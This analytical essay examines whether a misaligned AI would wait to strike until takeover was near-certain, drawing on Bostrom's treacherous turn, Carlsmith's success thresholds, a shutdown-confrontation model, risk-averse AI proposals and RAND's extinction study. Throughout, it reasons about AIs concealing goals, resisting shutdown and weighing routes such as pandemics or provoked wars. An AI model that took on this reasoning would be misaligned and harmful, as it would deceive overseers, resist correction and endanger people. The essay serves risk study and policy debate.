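# Would a strategic AI adversary avoid attempts that might fail, and would humanity respond if one did?

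## The argument that a strategic adversary would avoid a failed attempt

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Researchers who worry about such systems often describe the worst case as a takeover, in which the AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away people's power over their own future. In many of these accounts, no earlier AI attempts a takeover and fails publicly, because an AI capable enough to try would also be capable enough to wait until it was very unlikely to fail.

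Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could fix what they found. If a strategic AI adversary would avoid attempts that might fail, people won't have a failed takeover attempt to learn from and have to get the precautions right in advance. Otherwise, a great deal depends on what governments and companies do in the months after the first failed attempt. The response the adversary expects is also its main reason to avoid failure, so whether it would risk an attempt depends partly on whether it expects humanity to respond.

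A *strategic adversary* is an agent that chooses actions based on their expected long-run results and accounts for how people will react. Here, the adversary is a misaligned AI system unless a human attacker is specified. A *catastrophe route* is a broad way the adversary could kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity, such as an engineered pandemic or the capture of automated weapons.

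### The premises

1. The adversary plans for lasting results.
2. A failed attempt would cost it later chances, because people would respond.
3. Routes differ in reliability, and the adversary can tell which are better.
4. Holding off for a better chance is affordable.
5. So the adversary picks a reliable route and hides until it is ready, and people see few or no failed attempts.

Writers on AI risk usually combine these steps. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been pessimistic about AI, argues in a sentence or two of *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that an artificial superintelligence will give its developers and the wider world no cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. Considered separately, the steps differ greatly in strength.

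Premise 1 excludes many AI systems. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for an AI to seek power at all. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack its way to more computing power, however useful that would be. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for building AIs that care about the unbounded future, though he thinks jobs like growing a company over five years require some patience. He also allows that long horizons could arise by accident in training. Premise 1 is therefore best read as defining which systems the argument covers, while leaving open how common they are.

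Premise 2 depends on what Carlsmith calls *failure aversion*, meaning how bad the adversary considers trying and failing. He treats the AI as choosing between its best rogue option and its best law-abiding one, and compares it to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. Her decision depends partly on how much she dreads being caught and how content she is with the job she would be risking. Such factors, together with the size of the prize, set the *success threshold*, the lowest chance of success at which an attempt serves the adversary's own goals better than holding off.

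How much a failure sets the adversary back depends on the kind of failure. A *partial success* does serious harm but leaves people able to organise against the adversary. For a long-term planner, that may be the worst result, because it gives everyone else a reason to act and a known adversary to act against. An *unnoticed failure*, which nobody detects or recognises as an attempt, does the adversary almost no harm. Other failures fall between these two. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down with an AI that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. People may detect the second system too, but still be unable to get rid of it. Premise 2 therefore needs a *decisive response*, meaning action strong, fast and well-aimed enough to remove the adversary's later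 chances, not just attention, hearings and minor rules.

The third premise is about *first-attempt reliability*, the probability that a route achieves the adversary's aim the first time it is tried. The adversary has to rank the routes and also know when the best one is good enough, which is much harder. An AI that ranks every route correctly but overrates them all will strike too soon. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another of Carlsmith's essays, assumes that the AI's view of its own chances is at least decently calibrated. That assumption is fair for the sake of argument, but it is a strong one, because no one has ever attempted an AI takeover and there is no track record against which to check an estimate.

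Even the pessimists make claims that support different conclusions about premise 4. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines an AI that spends years or decades gathering resources and influence before any hostile move. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He uses this to argue that people cannot just decline to build such systems, but it is equally a problem for a patient AI, which would face several new rivals within two years.

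Step 5 makes a claim about what the adversary does and another about what people see, and the second doesn't quite follow from the first. An adversary that waits for a 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten. If many such adversaries act separately, somebody will probably see one of them fail. The conclusion "few or no failed attempts" is safe only if the threshold for acting is very high or there are very few adversaries.

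### From the treacherous turn to the single strike

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An extract, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, presents it as a story. Automation spreads, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Engineers trace the accidents to the machines' poor judgement and build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in a sealed environment, finds that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent, and releases it.

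Bostrom argues that the lesson can hold for weak systems and reverse for strong ones. He calls the reversal the *treacherous turn*: an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough, and starts to remake the world to suit its own goals. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains why the change would be so abrupt. An agent does best by trading with others and looking friendly to the operators who could switch it off, until it reaches a level of capability at which it can take what it wants and resist shutdown. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compare the AI to King Lear's two elder daughters, who flattered their father until he had given them the kingdom. They argue that revealing misaligned goals while humans still control deployment, modification and shutdown would be self-defeating.

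The AI turns against humans once it has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. With that advantage, it can act openly because any attempt to stop it will fail. Before that, it has a reason to conceal its plans.

Even a long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an AI means well, because a patient adversary would pass the same tests. Carlsmith's 2021 report applies this reasoning to *warning shots*, which here means events short of irreversible catastrophe that lead the people who matter to conclude that a far worse one is possible. Carlsmith uses the term more loosely, for power-seeking that people catch in comparatively weak systems. He expects fewer warning shots as systems improve, whether or not the underlying problem has gone away, because a more capable system is better at predicting which bids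 for power people will detect. The period of open misbehaviour could even be very short, or never happen, since an AI aware enough to see why power is useful may also be aware enough to see the danger of being caught.

Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, drew a more hopeful conclusion from gradual progress. He argued that if AI systems develop dangerous goals, people should notice some sign of it well before a catastrophe, and presumably would not keep building systems that repeatedly fail in this way. Much of the disagreement is about whether the inclination to seize power will appear in AI systems well before the skill of hiding it. If it appears some years earlier, people will be able to see the signs Garfinkel expects. Carlsmith worries that the inclination and the skill will appear at nearly the same time.

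In Yudkowsky's starker illustration, an AI orders proteins by email and persuades an unwitting person to mix them, producing microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere into human bodies and "strike on a timer". He writes that losing to such a mind looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second". In his account, the AI first seriously considers striking when it fully expects to win and thinks another month of growth is too unlikely to change its preferred strategy to be worth the wait. If it strikes only then, people have no failed attempt to learn from.

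One objection is that killing everyone is a poor way to win. AI Impacts, in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, points out that both sides can lose a conflict ("TAI" is transformative AI). If everyone suddenly died in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to keep the power stations running. This objection uses premise 1 against the idea of a sudden strike. An adversary that wants lasting results must first arrange to survive without people, which takes time and may be visible. Yudkowsky's reply, in effect, is that a sufficiently powerful mind would not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure, and that its machines would do the building.

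In Bostrom's classic version of the argument, the AI holds back because it is still weak enough to lose. Yudkowsky's classic version barely needs a motive for restraint, because by the time the AI acts, it is very unlikely to fail. Carlsmith makes the general point that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which can take over very easily and by many different methods, doesn't have to worry about the downsides of failing. Premise 2 matters for less powerful systems, which have a real chance of winning and a real chance of losing. For those systems, Carlsmith thinks the step from "power would be useful" to "the AI will try to take it" requires a much closer look at the AI's options and motives than the classic literature gave it.

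### Human attackers

People can also deliberately use AI to do terrible things. Reviews of the field, including Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this misuse from dangers that arise from the AI system's own goals. The distinction matters here because the argument for patience is much weaker when the adversary is a human with a grievance.

A terrorist who uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon may want revenge or publicity, and a plague that kills a million people and then burns out would give him both. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and call harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population "catastrophic" if recovery remains possible. A misaligned AI that wants permanent control would fail if humanity recovered, but the terrorist may not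 care whether it does. The threat of a worldwide crackdown also doesn't restrain a man who expects to die in the attack. Waiting carries its own risks for him, because he ages and the police may find him first, so he has little reason to hold out for a 90% chance of success if he is satisfied with 20%.

However, an attacker's reasons for patience depend on whether partial success would satisfy it, rather than simply on whether it is a human or a machine. A general who plans to use AI to take permanent control of a country has all the same reasons to be patient as Bostrom's AI, while a misaligned AI that cares only about the next hour has none of them.

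So the first great AI disaster, if there is one, could easily be a human's work, and people might learn the wrong thing from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical case of this. After an AI-assisted plague, the AI companies argue that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that the world must now let them hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

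### What the adversary expects people to do

Premise 2 is usually stated as the claim that people would respond, but the adversary acts on its forecast of that response, which can be wrong. If it overestimates the response, it hides for years to avoid a crackdown that would never have come. It is much better for humanity if the adversary underestimates the response, because it then tries early, at poor odds, and meets resistance it did not expect.

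The pessimists' claim that a strategic AI would avoid attempts that might fail is in tension with their claim that humanity would not respond to a failure. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." It also describes humanity's reaction so far to models that lied to their developers or tried to escape in laboratory tests as more or less a collective shrug, and calls it a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world respond properly. If that is true and a clever AI can see it, the AI has little to lose from a failed attempt and therefore a reason to try early and often. Yudkowsky and Soares can hold both views without contradiction because they expect a superintelligence to win on its first try, whatever people would have done afterwards. Someone who expects dangerous systems to be only somewhat stronger than their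 opponents cannot consistently claim both that an AI will wait because it fears us and that we would do nothing.

Premise 2 could still hold for an individual AI even if the world never coordinates, because the response that would deter it need not be global. Its developer can withdraw the model quickly, without a treaty or a new law, and retraining may be as final for that model as a worldwide ban.

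Bostrom had already noticed a gap in this argument. An AI that expects its programmers to replace it with a new design that has similar goals may be indifferent to its own termination. It might even malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure believe they have learned something and trust the next system more. Such an adversary cares about the future of its goals, and switching off one model does not threaten them. Only a response that affects its successors would threaten them, which means developers changing how they build AI systems or governments stopping them from building more. The adversary has to estimate whether people would go that far after a failed attempt.

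## How high a chance of success an adversary would require

Whether an adversary attempts a takeover depends on how the attempt compares with its best alternative. That comparison depends on what the adversary would gain, what it would have to do along the way, what it already has, and what would happen to it if the attempt failed.

### Going rogue or holding off

In Carlsmith's framework, the AI's best rogue option can succeed or fail. Success has a "pay-out", the power the AI ends up with, and a "path", everything it has to do to get there. Besides failure aversion and the AI's estimate of its chance of success, three attitudes matter:

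- **Non-rogue satisfaction:** how good the AI considers its best non-rogue option.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the pay-out.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it must do along the path.

In Carlsmith's example, an employee considers hacking her company's payment system and puts her chance of getting away with it at about 50%. Success would bring her roughly $10 million, but she would have to move abroad and live under a false identity. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms, and her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal. Failure could range from not getting into the system and returning to her desk unnoticed to being caught by the police.

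An employer can make an employee less likely to steal without making her more honest, for instance by raising her salary or hiring better auditors. Carlsmith calls this "option control", as opposed to "motivation control", which changes what the agent wants. Societies use both against theft, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage can largely ignore failure aversion. Suppose holding off is worth 40% as much to the AI as success. With a 99.9% chance of success, it would attempt a takeover unless failure were about 600 times as bad as success is good. Inhibition also matters less, because such an AI has many methods to choose from and can probably find one it doesn't object to. Its decision then depends on whether ruling the world would serve its goals any better than its best alternative.

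Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were very fast, but he doesn't take it for granted. Somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, some of them working on security and monitoring at the same company, and rival companies' systems would also be improving quickly. Even a superintelligence might therefore face a real risk of failing.

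### The threshold

A small model shows how the expected response affects an adversary's caution. Let success be worth S to the adversary, holding off N, and permanent removal 0. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and q the chance that a failure draws a decisive response, which permanently removes the adversary. If a failure draws no such response, the adversary carries on as before, which is worth N.

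The attempt succeeds with probability p and yields S. It fails without a decisive response with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) and yields N. In the remaining cases it yields nothing. The adversary therefore prefers to attempt when

pS + (1 − p)(1 − q)N > N,

which rearranges to

p > qN / (S − (1 − q)N).

The right-hand side is the success threshold. With S fixed at 100, it takes these values:

| Value of holding off (N) | Response certain (q = 1) | Even chance of response (q = 0.5) | Response unlikely (q = 0.1) |
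|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 90 | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% | 91% |

When N is 40, an adversary that is sure of a decisive response needs a 40% chance of success. If it thinks a response is only 10% likely, it needs only about 6%. An adversary that expects a weak response has much less reason to be careful, and if it expects no response, any chance of success is worth taking.

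Expecting a response doesn't by itself make an adversary wait until it is nearly sure of success. Even when a response is certain, the threshold is only N/S, so the adversary requires a 95% chance only if holding off is worth 95% as much to it as winning. An AI with modest goals might value holding off that highly, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would not value obedience alone that highly, because obedience gets it very few paperclips compared with owning everything. For such an AI, nearly all the value of holding off has to come from the prospect of a better attempt later, which depends on how its chances change over time.

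A weak response also gives the adversary more tries. Suppose it can repeat the attempt on the same terms until it wins or provokes a decisive response. The threshold for each attempt stays the same. With N at 40 and q at 0.1, an adversary exactly at the threshold has a 6.25% chance of winning each attempt and makes a little over six attempts on average. Its chance of eventually winning before people remove it is 40%, the same chance it would require from a single attempt if a response were certain. Such an adversary is willing to fail in public, and its first attempt fails about 94% of the time.

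Developers might also use what they learned from the failure to build successors that work against the adversary's goals, which could be worse for it than removal alone. If the adversary considers a decisive response as bad as success is good, that outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, and the thresholds in the row where N is 40 rise to 70%, 54% and 19%. Carlsmith calls this failure aversion, and it can make an adversary much more cautious even when it thinks a response is unlikely.

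The model assumes that the adversary maximises expected value and knows all the numbers, which nobody has measured for any AI. It treats failures that draw no decisive response as harmless to the adversary, although closer monitoring could still ruin its later chances. It also applies the same q to every attempt. In practice, the attempts most likely to succeed are probably also the largest and most alarming, so p and q would tend to rise together. A small probe has little chance of achieving anything by itself, but it may also be easy to mistake for a malfunction.

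### A formal model of confrontation

The value of holding off depends partly on how likely people are to shut the AI down anyway. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this risk. An AI earns one unit of reward for each time step it keeps running, and at each step humans have a fixed probability of shutting it down permanently. The AI can either accept that risk or "confront" the humans, which carries a one-time penalty but ends the risk of shutdown permanently.

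In the main example, the AI has a discount factor of 0.99, so it values a reward one step away at 99% of an immediate one, and it faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step. Continued obedience is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25 units. Confrontation is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 units, minus its cost. The AI therefore gains by confronting whenever the cost is below about 48.75 units, nearly half of the most it could earn. It gains about 47.75 units if the cost is 1 and loses about 1.25 if the cost is 50.

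An AI's willingness to confront depends heavily on its patience. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, an AI would give up only about 3.7 units of reward to eliminate the risk. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk per step, it would not confront even if it lost nothing but one step's reward, because it barely values the future it would gain.

Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted and misaligned AI will confront humans by default unless outside controls are extraordinarily strong. He also models a game in which the humans know the AI's incentives. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, the humans do best to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. He counts the AI's incentive to confront humans as significant only if confrontation improves its prospects by at least 5%, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

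The conclusion depends on a model in which confrontation always succeeds, so the question of how reliable an attempt must be does not arise. The AI's loss from confronting is also fixed, so it gains nothing by preparing, and its only sensible choices are to confront at once or never. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances or reduced that loss. Those more complex cases include an adversary that hides while it grows stronger.

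To add failure to his main example, suppose the AI loses everything if confrontation fails, and confrontation has no other downside. The AI then needs a chance of success above 50.25/99, or about 51%, to prefer confrontation. If the risk of shutdown per step is 0.1% instead of 1%, obedience is worth much more and the threshold rises to about 92%. If the risk is 10%, the threshold falls to about 9%.

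The prospect of shutdown can therefore make an adversary more cautious or less. An AI has a reason to be careful if people will reliably shut it down after a failed attempt, but if they are likely to shut it down whatever it does, it has little to lose and may take a risk early. Saklakov notes that an AI that expects an imminent shutdown might as well fight at once, but his calculations hold the risk of shutdown fixed. Ordinary commercial replacement could also encourage early attempts by an AI that cares about its own survival, because a model whose developer will retire it in six months has less to lose than one that expects to run for decades.

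### Whether useful power is worth pursuing

Saklakov relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that in a broad class of decision problems the best policy for most possible goals is to avoid being switched off. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such results support a much weaker conclusion than people draw from them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for an AI catastrophe depends on "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

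Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that most people would find ruling the world rather unappealing, apart from their slim chances of managing it. An agent like this values success (S) less than holding off (N), so no chance of success is high enough for it to make an attempt.

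Several of Thorstad's complaints about earlier theorems also apply to Saklakov's model. A theorem about avoiding shutdown needs a further argument to support a conclusion about seizing the world. Saklakov's misaligned AI is also amoral by definition, since its reward contains no penalty for harming people. Thorstad accepts that AIs may have imperfect moral motivation, as people do, but he wants an argument that their motivation would be bad enough to lead them to disempower everyone. He also objects to describing an AI as intelligent enough to defeat humanity while modelling its mind with simple reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring reward.

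Another objection is that developers don't choose goals at random, so a theorem about most possible goals doesn't show which goals they will actually produce. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if one assumes little about the designers, it follows only that agents tend to preserve their options, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. None of these tendencies straightforwardly favours a risky takeover. An AI that wants to keep its options open has a reason to avoid shutdown, but also to avoid a gamble that could leave it with no options.

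Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that Gallow deals mostly with single decisions, whereas dangerous power-seeking would involve a sequence of them. They think his brief treatment of sequences doesn't contradict the basic argument. They also answer the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme power is often no more useful for a goal than moderate power, and that the drawbacks of trying to disempower humanity may outweigh the benefits.

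They answer that the benefits would be very large and that a sufficiently superior AI could make the attempt easily, using few resources. An open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, has no limit in time or space, so more power always helps. The AI may also be able to seek power and work on its goal directly at the same time. They think even an AI that follows rules of thumb instead of calculating expected value could seek power, if training had rewarded habits that lead to power-seeking.

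These replies work well for an AI that is almost certain to win. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume that their AI has the capacity to dominate humanity, which is why they see little downside to an attempt. An AI that might well lose has to weigh the consequences of losing, so much of the objection still applies to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, and they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Thorstad and Gallow give reasons to doubt that many AIs would want to take over, but they don't show that those that did would be patient.

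### Risk-averse AIs and deals

S and N in the threshold formula measure how much the adversary values an outcome, and that value need not be proportional to the resources it gets. Most people value a second million dollars less than the first, and developers might be able to build AIs with a similar attitude. Elliott Thornley and his co-authors propose in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that companies train AIs to value each extra dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. They suggest this attitude is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world.

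Suppose two misaligned AIs each see a 50% chance of a successful takeover, and one is risk-neutral while the other is risk-averse. To keep the risk-neutral AI from rebelling, its developer has to offer it more than half the universe's resources. Giving up that much would be ruinous and might soon let the AI seize the rest. The AI also might not believe the offer. For the risk-averse AI, the paper uses the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, so the whole universe is worth barely more to this AI than a few hundred dollars. Even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

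Payment raises N by an amount that depends heavily on how much the AI trusts the promise. The $394 promise, believed at 51%, makes holding off worth about half as much as success. A promise of $800 that the AI fully believed would make holding off worth 99.97% as much as success, so the AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. If the AI expected a weaker response, with only a 10% chance that failure would end the payments and everything else, it would still need a 99.7% chance of success under the trusted $800 promise, but only about 9% under the doubtful $394 one.

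The arrangement works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so it would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. *Risk-Averse AIs* focuses on earlier, weaker systems. Even these may have good reasons to doubt that they will be paid, because developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and both companies and users are likely to make it fake offers. The paper's main remedy is to actually pay AIs, both during training and afterwards, to build a long record of kept promises.

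The degree of risk aversion doesn't have to be exact. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the example would want about $3.94 million for its work, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a superintelligence. An AI that is too risk-averse, however, might prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a larger but less certain wage.

Developers can feasibly train AIs only on choices with small stakes, so the caution would have to carry over to choices about the whole universe. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether it does, mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before training, the model chose a safe "Cooperate" option in 2.45% of cases with astronomical stakes. After training on small gambles, it chose that option in about 46% to 67% of cases, depending on the training method. Other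 small models gave similar results, and the training did little harm to general ability.

That is a large change, but even the best method left the model choosing something else about a third of the time, and a takeover may need only one AI to take the gamble once. The experiment also tested how models choose between gambles described to them. A capable AI that was hiding its goals might give cautious answers in training and act differently when the opportunity was real. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can shift an AI's stated attitude to risk than that the shift would hold in an actual attempt.

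A developer can also make a deal with an AI that nobody has trained to be risk-averse, provided the AI is weak enough. *Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a scenario in which a misaligned model called CoCo-Q is used for a short time and never attempts a takeover, and nobody learns that it was misaligned. Its developer then deploys a more capable misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. Redwood thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have averted this, because people would have learned of the problem in time to be more careful with CoCo-R.

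A model in CoCo-Q's position probably has a poor chance of taking over and little to look forward to if it stays quiet, so an offer only has to be better than those two options. Redwood acknowledges that powerful AIs whose preferences keep scaling with how much they get would ignore the offer and try to take over. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives an example of how much more a risk-neutral AI would demand than a risk-averse one. Suppose a useful piece of safety work would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. The risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do the work, while the risk-averse AI would want $1.99.

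A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Forethought published, would remove the possibility of warning shots, since the only AIs that still rebelled would be those nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI that revealed its misalignment in exchange for payment would have a similar effect to a warning shot, without the damage. That would certainly be much safer, but a confession that a company has paid for is easier to dismiss than an attack, especially if few people outside the company can examine the evidence.

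## What makes a route to catastrophe likely to succeed the first time

An adversary that requires a 90% chance of success will rarely find a long plan that meets that requirement. If a plan has ten steps that must all work, and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time. For the plan to reach 90%, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

A plan's chance of succeeding the first time also depends on whether the adversary can rehearse it, whether people can see the preparations, whether survivors can recover, and whether the adversary still needs human industry afterwards.

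### Steps that must all work

The 35% figure treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are. Suppose defences are equally likely to be weak, so that each step works 99% of the time, or strong, so that each works 81% of the time. An average step still works 90% of the time, but the chance that all ten work rises from 35% to about 51%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about safeguards, which may all fail together if they share infrastructure, institutions or a mistaken assumption.

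The figure also assumes that a single error ends the plan. How well AI agents recover from errors is unclear, and much of the debate relies on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a human would need. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes 50% of the time.

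Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. On this model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about 70 times shorter than those it completes half the time, and for 99.9% they are about 700 times shorter. Ord took the constant failure rate as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than the model predicts, succeeding more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks rather than about 6%.

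Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In an older METR dataset, such runs suggest that the failure rate for five leading models rises at some point within a task, but in newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao's analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

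This dispute matters most at the high success rates a cautious adversary would want. If METR's type of curve held at those rates, tasks an AI completes 99% of the time would be between 99 and about 380 times shorter than tasks it completes half the time, compared with 70 times shorter on Ord's original model. METR's researchers say they cannot confidently measure success rates as high as 95%. The tasks also involve no other agents, so nobody is trying to stop the AI. The results suggest that an AI able to do something half the time may be very far from doing it reliably, but they don't measure how often a takeover would fail.

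### Rehearsal, visibility, recovery and dependence

A route to catastrophe is more likely to succeed the first time if the adversary can rehearse it, as a burglar can practise on an identical lock. A world war can't be rehearsed as a whole, so the attempt itself would be the first real test of how the parts of the plan fit together, and the adversary's estimate of its chances would be less reliable. However, people may notice rehearsals.

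A plan that would otherwise have worked can fail because people discover the preparations. If the preparations take two years and people have a 3% chance of discovering them in any month, the adversary has only about a 48% chance of finishing them undetected. Physical preparations are usually harder to hide than digital ones, because they involve buildings, deliveries and workers who may talk.

An attack that causes a catastrophe may still fail to achieve the adversary's aim if people later recover. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the chance that people avoid permanent loss afterwards. If an attack has a 60% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and people would eventually recover from three in four of them, the first attempt has only a 15% chance of causing permanent loss. People live in many places and circumstances, so an event that destroys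 one society may leave others able to rebuild. Grey and Segerie consider a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers extremely unlikely. An adversary that was still active among the survivors would presumably make recovery less likely.

The last property is how much the AI depends on people. As AI Impacts argued, an attack that kills the workforce also threatens an AI that still needs workers. This dependence would also help the survivors, because only they could keep the AI running.

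### RAND's assessment of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as success.

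The team examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate climate change, and their confidence differs greatly between the three. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions:

- **Nuclear war:** The authors "could find no plausible way" for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive.
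- **Pandemics:** The authors could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out.
- **Deliberate climate change:** The authors call this a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to their hypothesis, but they find it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

Survivors are the main obstacle on every route. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. Some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them after the society maintaining the AI had begun to collapse.

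RAND researchers conclude that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while staying hidden, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. They think the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. They don't regard the combination as impossible, and Vermeer says someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to.

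The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could do what it liked with humanity. The Observatory also points out that RAND chose the three scenarios, and that a far more intelligent system need not stick to them.

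The first objection is a good one, because an adversary that wants power doesn't need to kill every survivor. RAND's doubts about extinction therefore apply much less to permanent disempowerment. But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how easy disempowerment would be. The Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and they were free again five years later because other countries had kept fighting. An AI seeking permanent control of the world would have to make everyone surrender permanently.

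The second objection, that an AI may well find a route nobody has thought of, is harder to draw conclusions from because nobody can estimate how reliable such a route would be. It gives equal reason to distrust the claim that all routes are unreliable and the claim that a reliable one must exist.

### Four kinds of route

RAND's scenarios don't include disrupting infrastructure or slowly gaining influence. The table compares these two routes with two closer to RAND's, using the same properties. Its entries are rough judgements that assume the AI still depends on human industry.

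| Route | Rehearsal | Visibility of preparation | Recovery by people | Effect on the industry the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden mass-casualty attack | Only in parts | Substantial, if it needs physical work | Likely unless almost everyone dies | Severe, because the workforce dies |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Only in parts | Often low | Likely, through repair and substitutes | Severe, because the AI uses the same systems |
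| Provoked war between states | None for the war itself | Often low | Likely, though perhaps very slow | Severe, and hard to limit |
| Slow influence without violence | Constant, through ordinary work | High, but it looks lawful | Easy at first, harder as dependence grows | Small |

A sudden attack gives people little time to respond once it begins. But almost everything has to go right in advance, and the survivors know that something has attacked them.

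Disrupting infrastructure seems likely to succeed only partially. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a financial collapse or a communications failure does not by itself lead to extinction, and people have strong reasons to restore whatever stops working. The attempt would also antagonize people and damage the adversary's own power supply.

An adversary that tries to provoke a war depends on governments it does not control. It may be able to start a crisis, but leaders can back down, call each other or fight a much smaller war than it wanted. The Observatory notes that RAND treats AI-driven deception leading to the use of nuclear weapons as a serious risk, but not an existential one. Starting a war is therefore much easier than ending up in charge after it.

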